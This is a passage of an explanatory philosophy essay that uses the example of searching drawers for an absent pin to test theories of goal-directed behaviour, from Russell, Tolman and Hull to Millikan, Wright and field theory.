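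- A behaviour-cycle is a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts it.
- The purpose of the cycle is "the result which brings it to an end", normally with a period of quiet, provided nothing interrupts it.
- The animal desires that purpose while the cycle is in progress.

An accident, in this sense, happens when purely physical laws take over the body's movements, as when an animal falls off a cliff.

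Russell believed these definitions also applied to people. They do not mention an idea of food, and they do not require anything in the future to cause the animal's behavior. He thought discomfort causes it, and that a bird building its first nest cannot foresee the young it will raise there. People can also be wrong about their own purposes, since only experience shows what relieves a discomfort.

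However, the second definition identifies the purpose with whatever actually ends the cycle, so a searcher who gives up would again count as having aimed at giving up, or at nothing. Whether someone at the second drawer wants a pin would also depend on whether one turns up later. In *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, Baumann quotes the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who said in his Cambridge lectures that what you wish now is not a matter of future experience, because your wish may never be fulfilled.

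Russell's first definition suggests a repair, because it refers to movements that *tend* to cause a result. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, considers a version on which the purpose is whatever tends to end such cycles, even if something else ended this one. A search could then have a pin as its purpose in a house without pins, because similar searches elsewhere often end with one. But we have to know which searches count as similar. Most searches by people who want pins may end with a pin, but if we include every occasion on which someone opens several drawers, more of them probably end with a pair of socks. We would normally pick out the right group by its purpose, which is what the definition was meant to identify. Griffin adds that, on this version, a police force that rarely catches anyone would be trying to let criminals escape.

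### From one result to a range of conditions

Tolman's definition also takes account of how a creature varies its behaviour. He developed it in *Behaviorism and purpose* (1925) and *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932). A doctoral dissertation, *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980), states the thesis that Tolman shared with the philosopher Stephen Pepper: a creature acts with purpose G if and only if it persists until G and is docile with respect to G. It persists until G if, when its first response is not followed by G, it tends to vary its responses until one is. It is docile with respect to G if it tends to learn from its failures, as Perry required, and so reaches G more quickly on later occasions. Both conditions concern tendencies, so a creature can meet them without having reached G this time.

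The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite emphasised circumstances, calling behaviour plastic with respect to a goal if the creature can reach that goal in different circumstances by different chains of causes. The wider the range of circumstances in which the creature would succeed, the more plastic its behaviour is. Kodaj still builds a definition of teleology on this idea in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*.

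Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) made the idea more exact with the concept of directive correlation, which relates a response R and a simultaneous circumstance E to a later result G. R is directively correlated with E in respect of G if a change in some earlier factor could have changed both R and E, and every matching pair that resulted would have brought about G, while mismatched pairs would not. For example, E could be the drawer that contains a pin, R the drawer from which the searcher takes something, and G having a pin. Where somebody put the pin this morning determines E, and it also determines R because the searcher sees the pin on opening the right drawer. The matching pairs lead to having a pin, but reaching into drawer 1 when the pin is in drawer 2 does not. Sommerhoff also required the actual pair to bring about G, so by his definition nothing in a pinless house is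 directively correlated with having a pin.

Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence. As Bedau reports, Nagel held that a system is persistent with respect to a state if it can adjust, within limits, to whatever might keep it from that state. Following Sommerhoff, he added that the variables must be independent, so that each could have any value, within limits, whatever the others were. The positions of the pin and the searcher's hand are independent. No law of nature prevents the hand from being in drawer 1 while the pin is in drawer 3, so if the two come together, the search has brought them together.

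These definitions differ in detail, but they suggest a general form: behaviour is directed at G if, across a range of conditions, the creature would do what leads to G.

### Four drawers and five conditions

For the search of the drawers, the conditions are the places where the pin might be.

| Where the pin is | What the searcher would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer 1 | Open drawer 1, take the pin and stop | Has a pin |
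| Drawer 2 | Open drawers 1 and 2, take the pin and stop | Has a pin |
| Drawer 3 | Open drawers 1 to 3, take the pin and stop | Has a pin |
| Drawer 4 | Open all four drawers and take the pin | Has a pin |
| Nowhere in the house | Open all four drawers | Has no pin |

The search fails in the fifth condition, but the conditional still holds, because the person in the pinless house would have taken the pin from drawer 2 if it had been there. The conditional does not hold for the cleaner who dusts the drawers every Friday, because the cleaner would open all four in every row and leave the pin where it was.

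When we imagine the pin in drawer 2, we have to keep the searcher the same. Perhaps there would be a pin in the house only if the searcher had taken up sewing, and then they would have known where it was and not needed to search. This does not count against the conditional, which is about what the searcher would do if they had the same torn hem and knew no more than they do now, and only the contents of the drawers were different.

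We also have to choose the range without looking at the results. If we could include only the conditions in which G comes about, we could pick just the throws that land on six and conclude that a falling die is directed at a six. The range should therefore include conditions in which the pin is within reach but the searcher might miss it, for example because it has slipped under the lining of drawer 3. "Would" then has to mean "usually would", or something weaker for clumsy searchers. Griffin's police force may catch few criminals, but it would presumably catch fewer if it stopped trying, and its patrols do not help criminals escape. We therefore don't need to sort its activities by purpose before saying that it aims at arrests.

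The conditional must also apply to the whole procedure rather than to each movement. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, Bennett proposes in *Cognitive ethology* that an animal with goal G reliably does whatever would soon bring about G, if it is physically able to. But when the pin is in drawer 3, the searcher opens drawer 1 first, even though opening drawer 3 would get the pin soonest. When there is no pin, no movement would produce one, so Bennett's generalisation gives no reason to expect the searcher to open any drawer. It is better to say that opening the drawers in turn is a procedure that would lead to a pin in the first four conditions, and that the searcher also follows it in the fifth.

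### Perpetual motion and marbles in bowls

If the goal is impossible, every row of the table ends without success, like the last one. No arrangement of wheels and weights will give an inventor a perpetual motion machine. If we require at least one row to end in success, the inventor doesn't have the goal of building one. Without that requirement, the conditional is trivially true of everybody, even people who aren't trying to build one, much as Forbes's definition was trivially true of the search for the largest whole number. Griffin observes that all the attempts to find a perpetual motion machine or the elixir of life, taken together, may show many tendencies, but none that could plausibly be what the searchers wanted.

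Baumann discusses a kind of disposition that might help. His example is a desire to travel to Paris from far away within ten minutes and at little cost. He knows this won't happen, so the desire leads to no particular behaviour, but he would smile and say yes to a credible offer. He doubts that the idea would work for impossible things. It may work better than he suggests, because an offer can be credible even if nobody could fulfil it. A swindler with a motor hidden in a wheel could end the inventor's search. But this would define the goal by what the inventor would take for success rather than by what the behaviour would lead to.

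The general form excludes the inventor but includes a marble in a bowl. Bedau uses this example against Nagel because the marble is both plastic (it rolls to the bottom wherever we release it) and persistent (it returns there after a push). Nagel hoped that independence would exclude such cases. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the spread matches the speed only because of how someone has put the system together. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, since nothing returns it to the bottom once we have smashed the bowl.

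Bedau concludes that goal-directed behaviour must have some value. A woodpecker's hunt for grubs is good for the woodpecker, while a marble's rolling need not be good for anyone. But a pin that never turns up does nobody any good, so we would have to say that it would have been useful or, as Bedau allows in a note, that someone believed it would be. Docility excludes the marble more directly, as it excluded the fragile glass, but it also excludes the steam governor, which Nagel wanted to include.

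### The punch in the stomach

Wittgenstein's best-known objection to this kind of theory is one sentence in his *Philosophical Remarks*. If he wanted to eat an apple, and someone took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, the theory implies that he had originally wanted the punch. He did not name Russell there, but Griffin has little doubt that Russell was the target.

Griffin also points out that Russell had used much the same argument in 1913 against William James, who held that a person's idea of their dog counts as knowledge of it if the idea can lead, step by step, to the dog. Russell imagined setting out for the next street to look for his dog and falling into a coal cellar, where the dog had also fallen. He would have found the dog without knowing where it was. Griffin changes the story so that the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so by Russell's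 later definition, falling into the cellar seems to be what he wanted.

Russell could reply that the fall and the punch are accidents, which his definition sets aside. The fall fits his account of an accident fairly well. The punch fits it less well, because the blow's mechanical effect on the body is not what takes away the appetite. Griffin and Baumann both object that we cannot tell what counts as an accident until we know the purpose. In Griffin's example, a bottle slips from someone's fingers and smashes. We call this an accident because we assume the person wanted a drink, but it could look exactly the same if they had wanted to drop a bottle.

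Baumann answers the punch example by distinguishing three things that can happen to a desire. It can simply cease, it can be satisfied, which brings pleasure or relief, or it can be fulfilled, meaning that what the person wanted comes about. The punch makes the desire for an apple cease without satisfying it. Baumann adds that the relief must come from the person's own behaviour, so a drug slipped into someone's coffee does not count. Tolman set a similar requirement in 1920, holding that a purpose is fulfilled only if an act triggered by the hunger removes the hunger's cause. Requiring the person's own action is too strict. If a neighbour drops in with a pin while the searcher is at the third drawer, the searcher has what they wanted, though nothing they did produced it.

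The general form does not need the requirement, because it concerns what the person would do across a range of conditions, not what happened to stop them. The person would cross the room to get the apples, but not to be punched by the man with the fists, even if they had provoked the punch by taking his apple. Wittgenstein's example is therefore a counterexample to defining the goal as whatever ends the behaviour, but not to defining it as what the behaviour would adapt to bring about.

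Wittgenstein's further point is harder to answer. He denied that wanting an apple is a hypothesis about what will remove a certain feeling. We can say "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me", whereas on Russell's account the pear would be what I had wished for. Likewise, a searcher who asked only for a pin may find one that is too thin for the cloth and carry on looking. Given such facts, the general form describes well what would serve the searcher. But that may differ from what the searcher had in mind, which is what Wittgenstein meant by the content of a wish.

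### Tired searchers and missing bananas

Many searches end without reaching their goal, because the searcher is tired or the telephone rings. Russell's list of interruptions includes the start of a new behaviour-cycle, which covers the telephone, but it does not include exhaustion. Russell took quiet as the normal sign that a cycle had reached its purpose, and an exhausted animal is also quiet. Tolman more carefully pointed out that Thorndike's caged cat might become so frightened by its bumps and bruises that it hid when the door opened, or so tired that it gave up. He would not say in either case that the cat had fulfilled its purpose.

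The conditional gives a reason to agree with Tolman. If the person at the drawers were aiming at exhaustion, running up and down the stairs would be quicker, and finding a pin in drawer 1 would be no reason to stop. A person who gives up because they are tired may start searching again after a rest, but usually has no reason to after finding a pin. The conditional can have been true of someone until the telephone rang, even if they lost interest in the hem during the call and never went back to the drawers.

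A change of goal that nobody can see is harder to deal with. In another of Griffin's examples, someone goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none left, and eats an apple. An observer sees a person walk to the bowl, take an apple and eat it with every sign of satisfaction. Griffin considers saying that the person would have eaten a banana if there had been one, but thinks that Russell's naturalism would not have let Russell appeal to mere possibilities. Others can say that the person would have taken the banana if the bowl had held both fruits, so the apple was only what they settled for. Similarly, someone who sets out to do seventy-five push-ups and collapses at fifty was not aiming at fifty, because with stronger arms they would have carried on.

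### A pin, a piece of steel or a belief

Scheffler's difficulty of multiple goals arises because too many results qualify as goals once we count what would happen under conditions that do not hold. A cat crouching at an empty mouse hole would catch a mouse if one came out, but its crouching would also get it a bowl of cream if somebody felt sorry for it. If we can choose the conditions freely, we can make either the mouse or the cream the goal.

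A result is a creature's goal only if the creature's behaviour would change with whatever leads to that result. If the cat would stay crouched at the hole even when it could get cream only by going to the kitchen, it isn't crouching there to get cream. Someone who found a ten-pound note in drawer 2 would probably pocket it, but would then open drawer 3, so the note is welcome but isn't what they are searching for.

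This does not help when several results come together. If all the pins are steel, a searcher who gets a pin also gets a thin piece of steel, and normally comes to believe that they have a pin. The same behaviour would end with all three. *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* considers seven objections to Tolman's thesis and finds that the thesis can answer all but one, which is of this kind. Suppose the laws of nature guarantee that G occurs exactly when H does. Then a response is followed by G whenever it is followed by H, so a creature that persists until G also persists until H, and one that is docile with respect to G is also docile with respect to H. By Tolman's definition, it has both goals. But someone searching for a pin is not trying to make their hand heavier, even though picking up a pin always makes it slightly heavier.

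Docility does help when a pin and another thin piece of steel can give different results. Drawer 2 might contain an offcut of steel wire. The searcher could try it in the hem, find that it slides out, and go on to drawer 3. Next time they would ignore bits of wire, but they would accept a brass pin. Both responses show that they are looking for a pin rather than a thin piece of steel.

The belief is harder to rule out, because a searcher who believes they have a pin will stop whether or not the belief is true. Suppose drawer 2 contains a convincing pin made of soft lead. The searcher takes it and stops looking. If a goal were simply what would end the search, the belief would be a better candidate than the pin. But the lead bends as soon as the searcher pushes it into the cloth. They start looking again, and in later searches they test a pin between their fingers before relying on it.

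Someone who wanted only the belief would do better to leave the pin untested. Russell thought that people often do want beliefs in this way, such as a belief in their own excellence, and that those with enough power punish anyone who tries to shake it. The searcher instead risks the belief by testing the pin, though one could still insist that they do this to make sure the belief lasts. We might answer by asking whether they would accept a drug that made them permanently certain that a pin was holding up the hem. Most people would presumably refuse, but only because they understood what the drug would do, so we could not use this test on a cat.

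In the pinless house there is no wire or lead pin to learn from, and the search may end before the searcher has tried anything in the cloth. Docility can narrow the choice there only through what the searcher would learn if they came across such things. Two people might open the same four drawers in the same way, even though one is ready to test a pin and the other would be content to think they had one. Some other difference between them, in their present condition or their past, must make different conditionals true of them.

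## What inside the searcher, or in its history, could fix the goal?

Two searches can look the same but have different goals. Psychologists and philosophers have tried to explain the difference by mechanisms inside the searcher, and by the searcher's past and surroundings. A successful proposal has to explain both why the search continues and why it is a search for a pin. Many proposals explain why the search continues much better than they explain why it is for a pin.

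### A fragment of the final act

Hull's chain of substitute stimuli lets a creature react to an event that has not happened yet, but a chain that only replays an old sequence has no aim. Hull therefore added a stimulus that lasts through the whole sequence, such as hunger cramps, and defined purpose as "a persisting core of sameness in the stimulus complexes". Because hunger is present at every step, it becomes linked to every act, including the last.

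He supposed that these links grow stronger towards the end of the series. In his numerical example, the sensation produced by the first act prompts the second act with a strength of 2. Hunger also prompts the second act with a strength of 2, the third with 3, the fourth with 4 and the fifth with 5. The fifth act's strength of 5 exceeds the second's combined strength of 4, so the creature skips straight to the fifth. Similarly, someone who has once multiplied 49 by 67 on paper may later answer 3283 at once.

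The last act in a maze is eating, which a rat cannot do until it reaches the food. Hull proposed in *Goal Attraction and Directing Ideas Conceived as Habit Phenomena* (1931) that some parts of eating, such as chewing movements, can start early because they do not interfere with running. These early movements, called the anticipatory goal response, produce sensations that can help steer the rat towards acts that have ended in eating.

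For someone with a torn hem, the last act is gripping a pin and pushing it through the cloth. The torn hem is the lasting stimulus, and the early fragment might be a slight pinching of finger and thumb. Habit can produce the pinch whether or not there is a pin in the house. The pinch may also be too small to see, so a searcher could have a bodily readiness for pins that nobody notices. Hull quoted Thorndike's report on cats that he let out of a box only when they licked themselves. Over many trials, the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with the tongue out. Hull thought any act used only as a stimulus would tend to shrink like this.

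But a shrunken fragment is also less specific. Fingers close on a pin, a needle and a small button in much the same way, and the less of the movement remains, the harder it is to tell which object it is for. We can call the pinch the beginning of using a pin only because this person's pinches have so often ended that way, so the fragment's aim comes from the past. The lasting stimulus doesn't supply an aim either, since Hull allowed that a strong red light, which has no aim, could play the same part as hunger.

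### Reference signals and models

Control theory uses a standard in place of the fragment. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), the American control theorist William Powers described organisms as systems that compare a perceptual signal, p, with a reference signal, r. The error is

e = r − p

and the system keeps acting while e is large.

Suppose each signal is a nerve firing rate between 0 and 100. A network of nerve cells combines sight and touch into p, which reaches 100 for a pin, 60 for a bit of wire and 10 for string. The torn hem sets r at 100. String leaves an error of 90, so the searcher pushes it aside. Wire reduces the error to 40, which may make the searcher pause before going on. In a house without pins, the error never comes near zero.

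Powers arranged such loops in levels, with higher loops setting the reference signals for lower ones. A loop for the hem could set r for pins at 100, then drop it to 0 once something is holding the hem. That would explain why finding a safety pin ends the search.

This mechanism works without a pin. But its reference signal is only a firing rate, and the button hunter's could also be 100. The two people differ in the network that produces p, which responds most strongly to pins in one person and to buttons in the other. This is progress, because someone could in principle study the network in a house that contains neither object, and it gives a physical basis to the claim that the person would have taken a pin. However, the lead pin that fooled the searcher would also drive p to 100 until it bent. Nothing in the firing rates makes it correct to respond to the steel pin and a mistake to respond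 to the lead one.

In *Purposive Explanation in Psychology*, the British philosopher Margaret Boden (1972) proposed a richer inner state, using computer programs as her main comparison. As Colby (1973) explained in a *Book Review*, a goal-state that has not come about cannot determine behaviour, but a system's concept or model of it can. A block-stacking program, for example, might store a description of the finished stack, compare it with the blocks on the table, and choose a move that will reduce the difference. The description would be in its memory from the start, and would remain there even if someone removed a block and made the stack impossible to finish.

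A person searching the drawers could similarly have a model of holding a pin, and know several ways to get there from an empty hand. Unlike a single firing rate, a model can have parts, so someone can combine "silver", "pin" and "left by my grandmother" even if no pin ever fitted all three.

Boden also answered Chisholm, who had challenged behaviourists to reword statements about seeking in purely physical terms. In *Intentionality and Physical Systems*, Boden (1970) accepted that nobody could make this translation, but argued that the features of intentionality might still depend entirely on physical processes. If so, the failure to translate does not show that a search needs more than a physical mechanism. This leaves open which physical facts make a model a model of a pin.

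### Wanting a pin and believing that drawers hold pins

The searcher's beliefs and desires might fix the goal. In *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1925), the philosopher C. J. Ducasse analyzed an act as purposive if the agent believes that it will lead to a certain result, desires that result, and acts because of the belief and the desire together. Richard Taylor gave nearly the same analysis in his 1950 rejoinder to Rosenblueth and Wiener, adding that the agent need not feel the desire or make the belief explicit.

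None of these conditions requires an actual pin. They distinguish someone looking for a pin from someone looking for a button, and both from someone who wants only to believe that they have a pin. They also cover foolish searches. Someone who opens the fridge because they wrongly think the family keeps its pins there is looking for a pin, even though fridges hardly ever contain one.

The belief condition is too strong because it excludes someone who looks in a drawer just in case, believing only that opening it might lead to a pin. This is easy to correct, and the corrected analysis probably describes human searches better than any of the purely behavioural definitions.

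How much of this does a creature need before it has a goal? *Folk-Psychological Explanations* offers a thermostat as the simplest illustration. It "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will bring this about, and closes the switch. The thermostat differs from a vending machine described by the philosopher Ned Block, which sells a Coke for a dime. After someone puts in a nickel, the machine enters a second state, in which it needs only one more nickel. Block compared this state to a desire for a nickel. But the machine never does anything because it "thinks" that doing so will get it a nickel, so the comparison leaves out the most basic feature of wanting.

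Perry's readiness has a similar gap. A person could be ready to accept a pin without doing anything to get one. Wanting a pin also involves acting on beliefs about how to get one, so a searcher who hears that there are pins in the shed will go there.

In *Teleology* (1976), the British philosopher Andrew Woodfield treated wanting as the central case of having a goal. A machine or a simple organism has a goal in an extended sense if it has an inner state that works like a desire. On this view, the torpedo circling in an empty sea is seeking a noise if something inside it works the way wanting a noise would work in a person. His account therefore allows for missing goal-objects even in machines. But to apply his test, we have to distinguish a state that works like a desire for a noise from one that works like a desire for a ship, so we need to know what gives a desire its object.

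### The same puzzle one step further in

Reference signals, models and desires may all be representations, which are inner states that stand for something and can do so wrongly or when the thing is absent. The main objection to relying on them is that they only move the puzzle from the searcher to its inner state. They explain how a searcher can be directed at a pin that does not exist by saying that it has an inner state directed at such a pin. But standing for a pin also seems to be a relation to a pin, so the three claims from the beginning return with the state in place of the searcher.

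Imagining something in the head that reads the state does not help, because that reader would have to know what "pin" means. If the reader knows this through another inner state, that state needs a reader too, and so on without end.

Resemblance can't fix the goal either. A mental picture of a pin resembles a needle as much as a pin, and it resembles another picture of a pin even more. The view that a mental state stands for whatever causes it has problems too. Pins cause thoughts of pins, but so do torn hems and bits of wire glinting in a drawer. And the grandmother's silver pin never existed, so it couldn't have caused the searcher's thought of it.

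Colby reports that Boden criticised the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for confusing a symbolic code with the information it codes. The distinction matters here because answering the objection requires explaining what makes something a code for pins. We might find the code for "pin" in a program and copy it out digit by digit without learning this. Programmers and users can settle what a computer's codes mean, but nobody assigned meanings to the states in a searcher's head.

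Still, representations solve part of the original problem. A missing pin cannot move anyone's hand, but an inner state can, because it exists at the right time. The objection does not affect this explanation, since it concerns only why the state counts as standing for a pin. To stop the regress, we need an answer that does not rely on another state with a meaning.

### What selection favoured a state for doing

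The American philosopher Ruth Millikan gave such an answer in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She started from biological functions. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is what a heart is for. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function. Something can also have a function it rarely performs. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but that is still their function, because the few that did so in the past are the reason there are sperm today.

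In this sense, a thing can have a function that it never performs. Millikan explained what representations stand for in the same way, by how they helped the mechanisms that use them. Her best-known example is the dance with which a honeybee directs other bees to nectar. The dance determines which way the other bees fly and how far. Selection favoured this system because bees that responded to the dances often found nectar where they were sent. A dance therefore stands for nectar at a certain place, even if a storm has stripped the flowers by the time the bees arrive.

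This stops the regress, because selection does not have to understand anything. The dance also shows how a state can have a new meaning. Perhaps no bee has ever danced at exactly this angle for this long, but the rule that connects dances with places still matches this dance to a place. Similarly, a desire for a pin could get its object from a general system for forming desires, which evolution and learning have kept because it often led creatures to get what they desired.

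Critics object that selection does not single out one object when two come together. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are usually flies. Its ancestors caught both, just as anyone who picks up a steel pin also picks up a piece of steel. Millikan replied that we should ask which feature explains why snapping helped the frog. Being dark did not feed it, so the frog's inner signal stands for food, not for a dark spot. Her reply also works for pins, which helped people mend hems because they were stiff and sharp, while a soft lead copy is not stiff. Her reply works less well where two useful features always come together, since both then explain the success.

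Another objection adapts a 1987 thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of him. If such a copy of the pin hunter walked into the house and started opening drawers, it would have no ancestors and would have learned nothing. It would therefore not be looking for a pin on Millikan's account, but it would be on Perry's, because it would have the same readiness as the original.

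Most people would probably side with Perry. It was hard to believe that an unseen pin in a fifth drawer could determine whether someone was searching, and an unseen past may seem no better. Unlike the pin, though, the past explains something about an ordinary searcher, namely why they have a mechanism that responds to pins. The copy has that mechanism only by luck. Millikan accepted that a creature without a history would have no thoughts or goals, which is consistent but hard to accept.

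Some philosophers want to keep her idea that a representation can be wrong without making it depend on ancestry. Barandiaran and Rama say in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that most work of this kind still relies on what evolution selected. They look instead to how an organism maintains itself now. They describe goals as temporary patterns towards which its perception and movement tend, each serving wider goals that ultimately connect with keeping the organism going. This would presumably give the swamp copy goals, since it breathes and eats like anyone else. But mending a hem is only distantly related to staying alive, and a button would help the copy survive as much as a pin would.

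### Behaviour that occurs because of what it tends to do

The American philosopher Larry Wright also relied on history, but he applied it directly to behaviour. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), he held that a creature does B for the sake of G if two conditions are met:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The second condition is close to Perry's 1917 standard, which required that an event's sequel help explain why the event happens. Wright, however, allowed natural selection to provide that explanation, so in his account a bird that migrates by pure instinct flies south for the sake of a warmer winter. Perry had refused to call such a bird purposive.

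Wright's first condition fails if we apply it only to the four drawers in this house, because opening them has no tendency to produce a pin. We have to apply his conditions to a kind of behaviour. Searching drawers does tend to turn up pins in the long run, and people do it partly for that reason, having found things that way before. The second condition also rules out the pair of socks that were a problem for Russell's definition, since the tendency of such searches to turn up socks is not why this person opens the drawers. Nor is their tendency to turn up pins why the cleaner opens them.

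But the person looking in the fridge fails both conditions. Opening fridges does not tend to produce pins, and the person does it only because they believe it might. To count this as a search for a pin, we have to replace the real tendency with one the searcher believes in, which takes us back to Ducasse and Taylor. Wright's conditions seem to suit instincts and well-practised habits better than searches based on a mistake.

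### Guidance by a surrounding field

In *An externalist teleology* (2021), the philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea locate the source of direction in a thing's surroundings rather than its past. They contrast their view with Wright's, which they read as treating most teleological explanations as metaphors. On their "field theory", a goal-directed thing moves within a larger physical structure that guides it. For a bacterium, this may be a chemical gradient spreading from food, and for a homing torpedo it is the sound from the ship. Because the field is present wherever the thing wanders, the thing can correct its errors and start from many places, which explains the persistence and plasticity that Nagel described.

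In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) understand fields broadly enough to include the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic, which together weigh about 96 million pounds at their summer peak. No single mosquito guides a herd of caribou, but the herd moves towards places with fewer mosquitoes.

McShea and Babcock argued in 2021 that guidance needs a source "with access to information about the goal", but they do not require that source to be the goal itself. If they did, the missing pin would be a counterexample to field theory, as it was to the 1943 requirement of signals from the goal. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock 2024) discusses a dung beetle rolling its ball away from a dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. The beetle keeps to a straight line by the Milky Way, which is neither its destination nor anything it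 wants. When experimenters fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles lost their way. Similarly, *Field goals* (2022) describes a self-driving car that follows satellite signals to a point on its route. Those signals could take it to an address where the house had burned down.

These examples show that a field can guide a search without coming from the target, but not that the field fixes the goal. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that we cannot predict which way a beetle will go from facts about its nerves unless we also know where the pile is and what is in the sky. That is true, but the sky would be the same for a beetle rolling its ball towards the pile. The sky provides a fixed direction, and something in the beetle makes that direction count as away from the pile. Likewise, in the pinless house, the layout of the rooms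 guides the pin hunter and the button hunter equally well.

Field theory has a second answer, which is more relevant to the pin. McShea and Babcock suggest that a desire is itself a field, presumably a large pattern of brain activity that surrounds the smaller mechanisms for thinking and moving. For example, someone walking to the post office to mail a letter stops to talk to a neighbour, and then a dog chases them off the pavement. On their account, the desire to mail the letter persists throughout and pushes the person back on course. They mean "surrounds" literally, and they call the idea speculative. Nothing known about the brain contradicts it, but they acknowledge that it has no positive support yet.

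Babcock and McShea use the idea to separate agents from things that merely have goals. A strong current, which is a field outside the body, can guide a swimmer out to sea. A swimmer who heads out to escape noisy children is instead guided by a want, which is outside the brain's motor centres but inside the swimmer. The pin hunter is an agent in this sense because the want persists whether or not there is a pin.

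If the speculation is right, it explains why someone goes back to the drawers after a telephone call, but not why the pattern of activity is a desire for a pin. A desire for a button could be just as large and long-lasting and surround the same motor centres.

In their 2021 paper, Babcock and McShea look for the origin of wants even further outside the searcher. The smell of a bakery can make passers-by want bread, but some wants and fears have no such source nearby. Babies as young as six months react to spiders that have never harmed them. Babcock and McShea trace this fear to the fields that shaped the child's brain before birth and, over a much longer period, to surroundings in which fearing spiders helped human ancestors survive. They too appeal to selection when no present field accounts for the object of a fear.

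García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that under field theory, too many physical processes count as having goals. He separates "terminal" processes, which run towards greater disorder, from "targeted" ones, which use the same physical tendencies to stay away from that end. This resembles Perry's distinction between a ball slowing down on a carpet and an organism making up for a disturbance. Living things are targeted and generate their own sources of guidance, which puts the source of the goal back inside the searcher.

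### Does a goal have to be good?

Field theorists accept that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl has a goal, though only to a very small degree. Bedau thinks such cases refute every theory that defines goals only by how systems work. Defenders of these theories usually reply that a ball is too simple, so he imagines more complicated systems.

Bedau concludes that complexity is the wrong thing to look for in a goal-directed system. Requiring at least two independent variables does not exclude a pendulum on a rubber band, because gravity acts on the weight while the temperature changes the length of the band. Requiring two independent forces that restore the goal-state excludes that pendulum, but not one with a steel weight swinging above a magnet. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep the amount of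 water in a mammal's blood steady, because they respond separately to the blood and not to each other.

Bedau then supposes that a creature has a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance, and stays upright by keeping the marble at the bottom. The marble rolls as before, but now its rolling serves a goal. Bedau argues that this is because the rolling is good for the creature, meaning that it serves interests the creature has regardless of what anyone else thinks of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but water is not good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests.

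The example is persuasive about organs. It is much less helpful for identifying the goal of a search, since a pin, a button and a hot meal might all do the searcher good. Some people also knowingly search for things that are bad for them, such as a hidden packet of cigarettes. If we say instead that the thing must seem good to the searcher in some way, then the searcher must already represent it.

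Woodfield reached a similar view in a different way. He held that in every explanation by purpose, something happens because it contributes to a good result, and that in deliberate action what matters is that the agent sees the result as good. Goodness may help to separate goals from mere end states, as Bedau wants, but we cannot use it to determine which good thing someone is looking for.

### The pin, the first aeroplane and perpetual motion

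A goal that no one has ever achieved is a harder test than an absent pin, because someone looking for a pin has handled other pins. In late 1903 the American scientist Samuel Langley twice tried to launch a powered aeroplane with a man aboard, and both times it fell into the Potomac. Nobody had yet made a controlled powered flight, so Langley had no past success to repeat. The inventors of perpetual motion machines are a harder case still, because no one could ever succeed. The table shows how far each proposal can explain what these people were after.

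| What fixes the goal | Absent pin | First aeroplane | Perpetual motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment of the final act | Yes, through past use of pins | Only fragments of similar acts | Only fragments of similar acts |
| Reference signal | Yes, if a network responds to pins | Only with a network for something never yet seen | No real machine could satisfy it |
| Model, or belief and desire | Yes | Yes, by combining known parts | Yes, by combining known parts |
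| Selected function | Yes | Only through a general rule | Unclear, as nothing could perform the function |
| Wright's two conditions | Yes, for searches of a kind that works | Doubtful | No |
| Field | Only if a desire is a field | Only if a desire is a field | Only if a desire is a field |
| A good for someone | Does not single out the pin | Does not single out flight | Must rest on what seems good |

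Langley's case is a problem for theories that rely on the past. Wright could point out that Langley had flown pilotless models in 1896, so building such machines had worked at a smaller scale. That explains his methods, but past success at putting a person in the air can't explain any of his acts, because acts of that kind had never done it.

Millikan can appeal to a rule, as she did for a new dance. But a bee's rule is simple, because it needs only a direction and a distance, and bees have used the same range of both for a very long time. A rule for human desires would have to cover aeroplanes, vaccines and peace treaties, and it is much harder to say what that rule would be.

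Field theory has an example of a new end-state, although it comes from growth rather than searching. Babcock and McShea describe experiments on flatworms, which regrow a head and tail after someone cuts them off. When researchers altered the electrical state of a worm's body, it grew a head at each end. When they cut off both heads, it grew two again, with no change to its genes. Selection presumably never favoured two-headed worms, yet this body reliably returns to that form. This is good evidence that a system's present state can fix an end that its ancestors never reached. But the two-headed form does exist, so the worm does not show how a state could be directed at something that never comes about.

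That requires something like Boden's models. The idea of a perpetual motion machine consists of ordinary parts: a wheel, turning, lifting a weight, and the absence of any supply of energy. Each part fits many real things, and only the combination is impossible. Even "the largest whole number" consists of ideas that make sense separately. A theory of models can therefore distinguish looking for the largest whole number from looking for a round square, which Montague's formula could not do. A reference signal without parts is less able to fix such a goal, because only fakes could satisfy it, like the wheel with a motor hidden inside, and the inventor was not trying to build a fake.

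The regress is also less threatening if models have parts, because then we only have to connect the parts with something, not the whole model. Past encounters and selection can help with that, since there have been plenty of wheels and weights. It is still unclear how a brain combines the parts. But the cat at the empty mouse hole may not need to combine anything, because its ancestors caught enough mice to give its crouching an object.

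## How does a search run, and when does it stop, if the target is absent?

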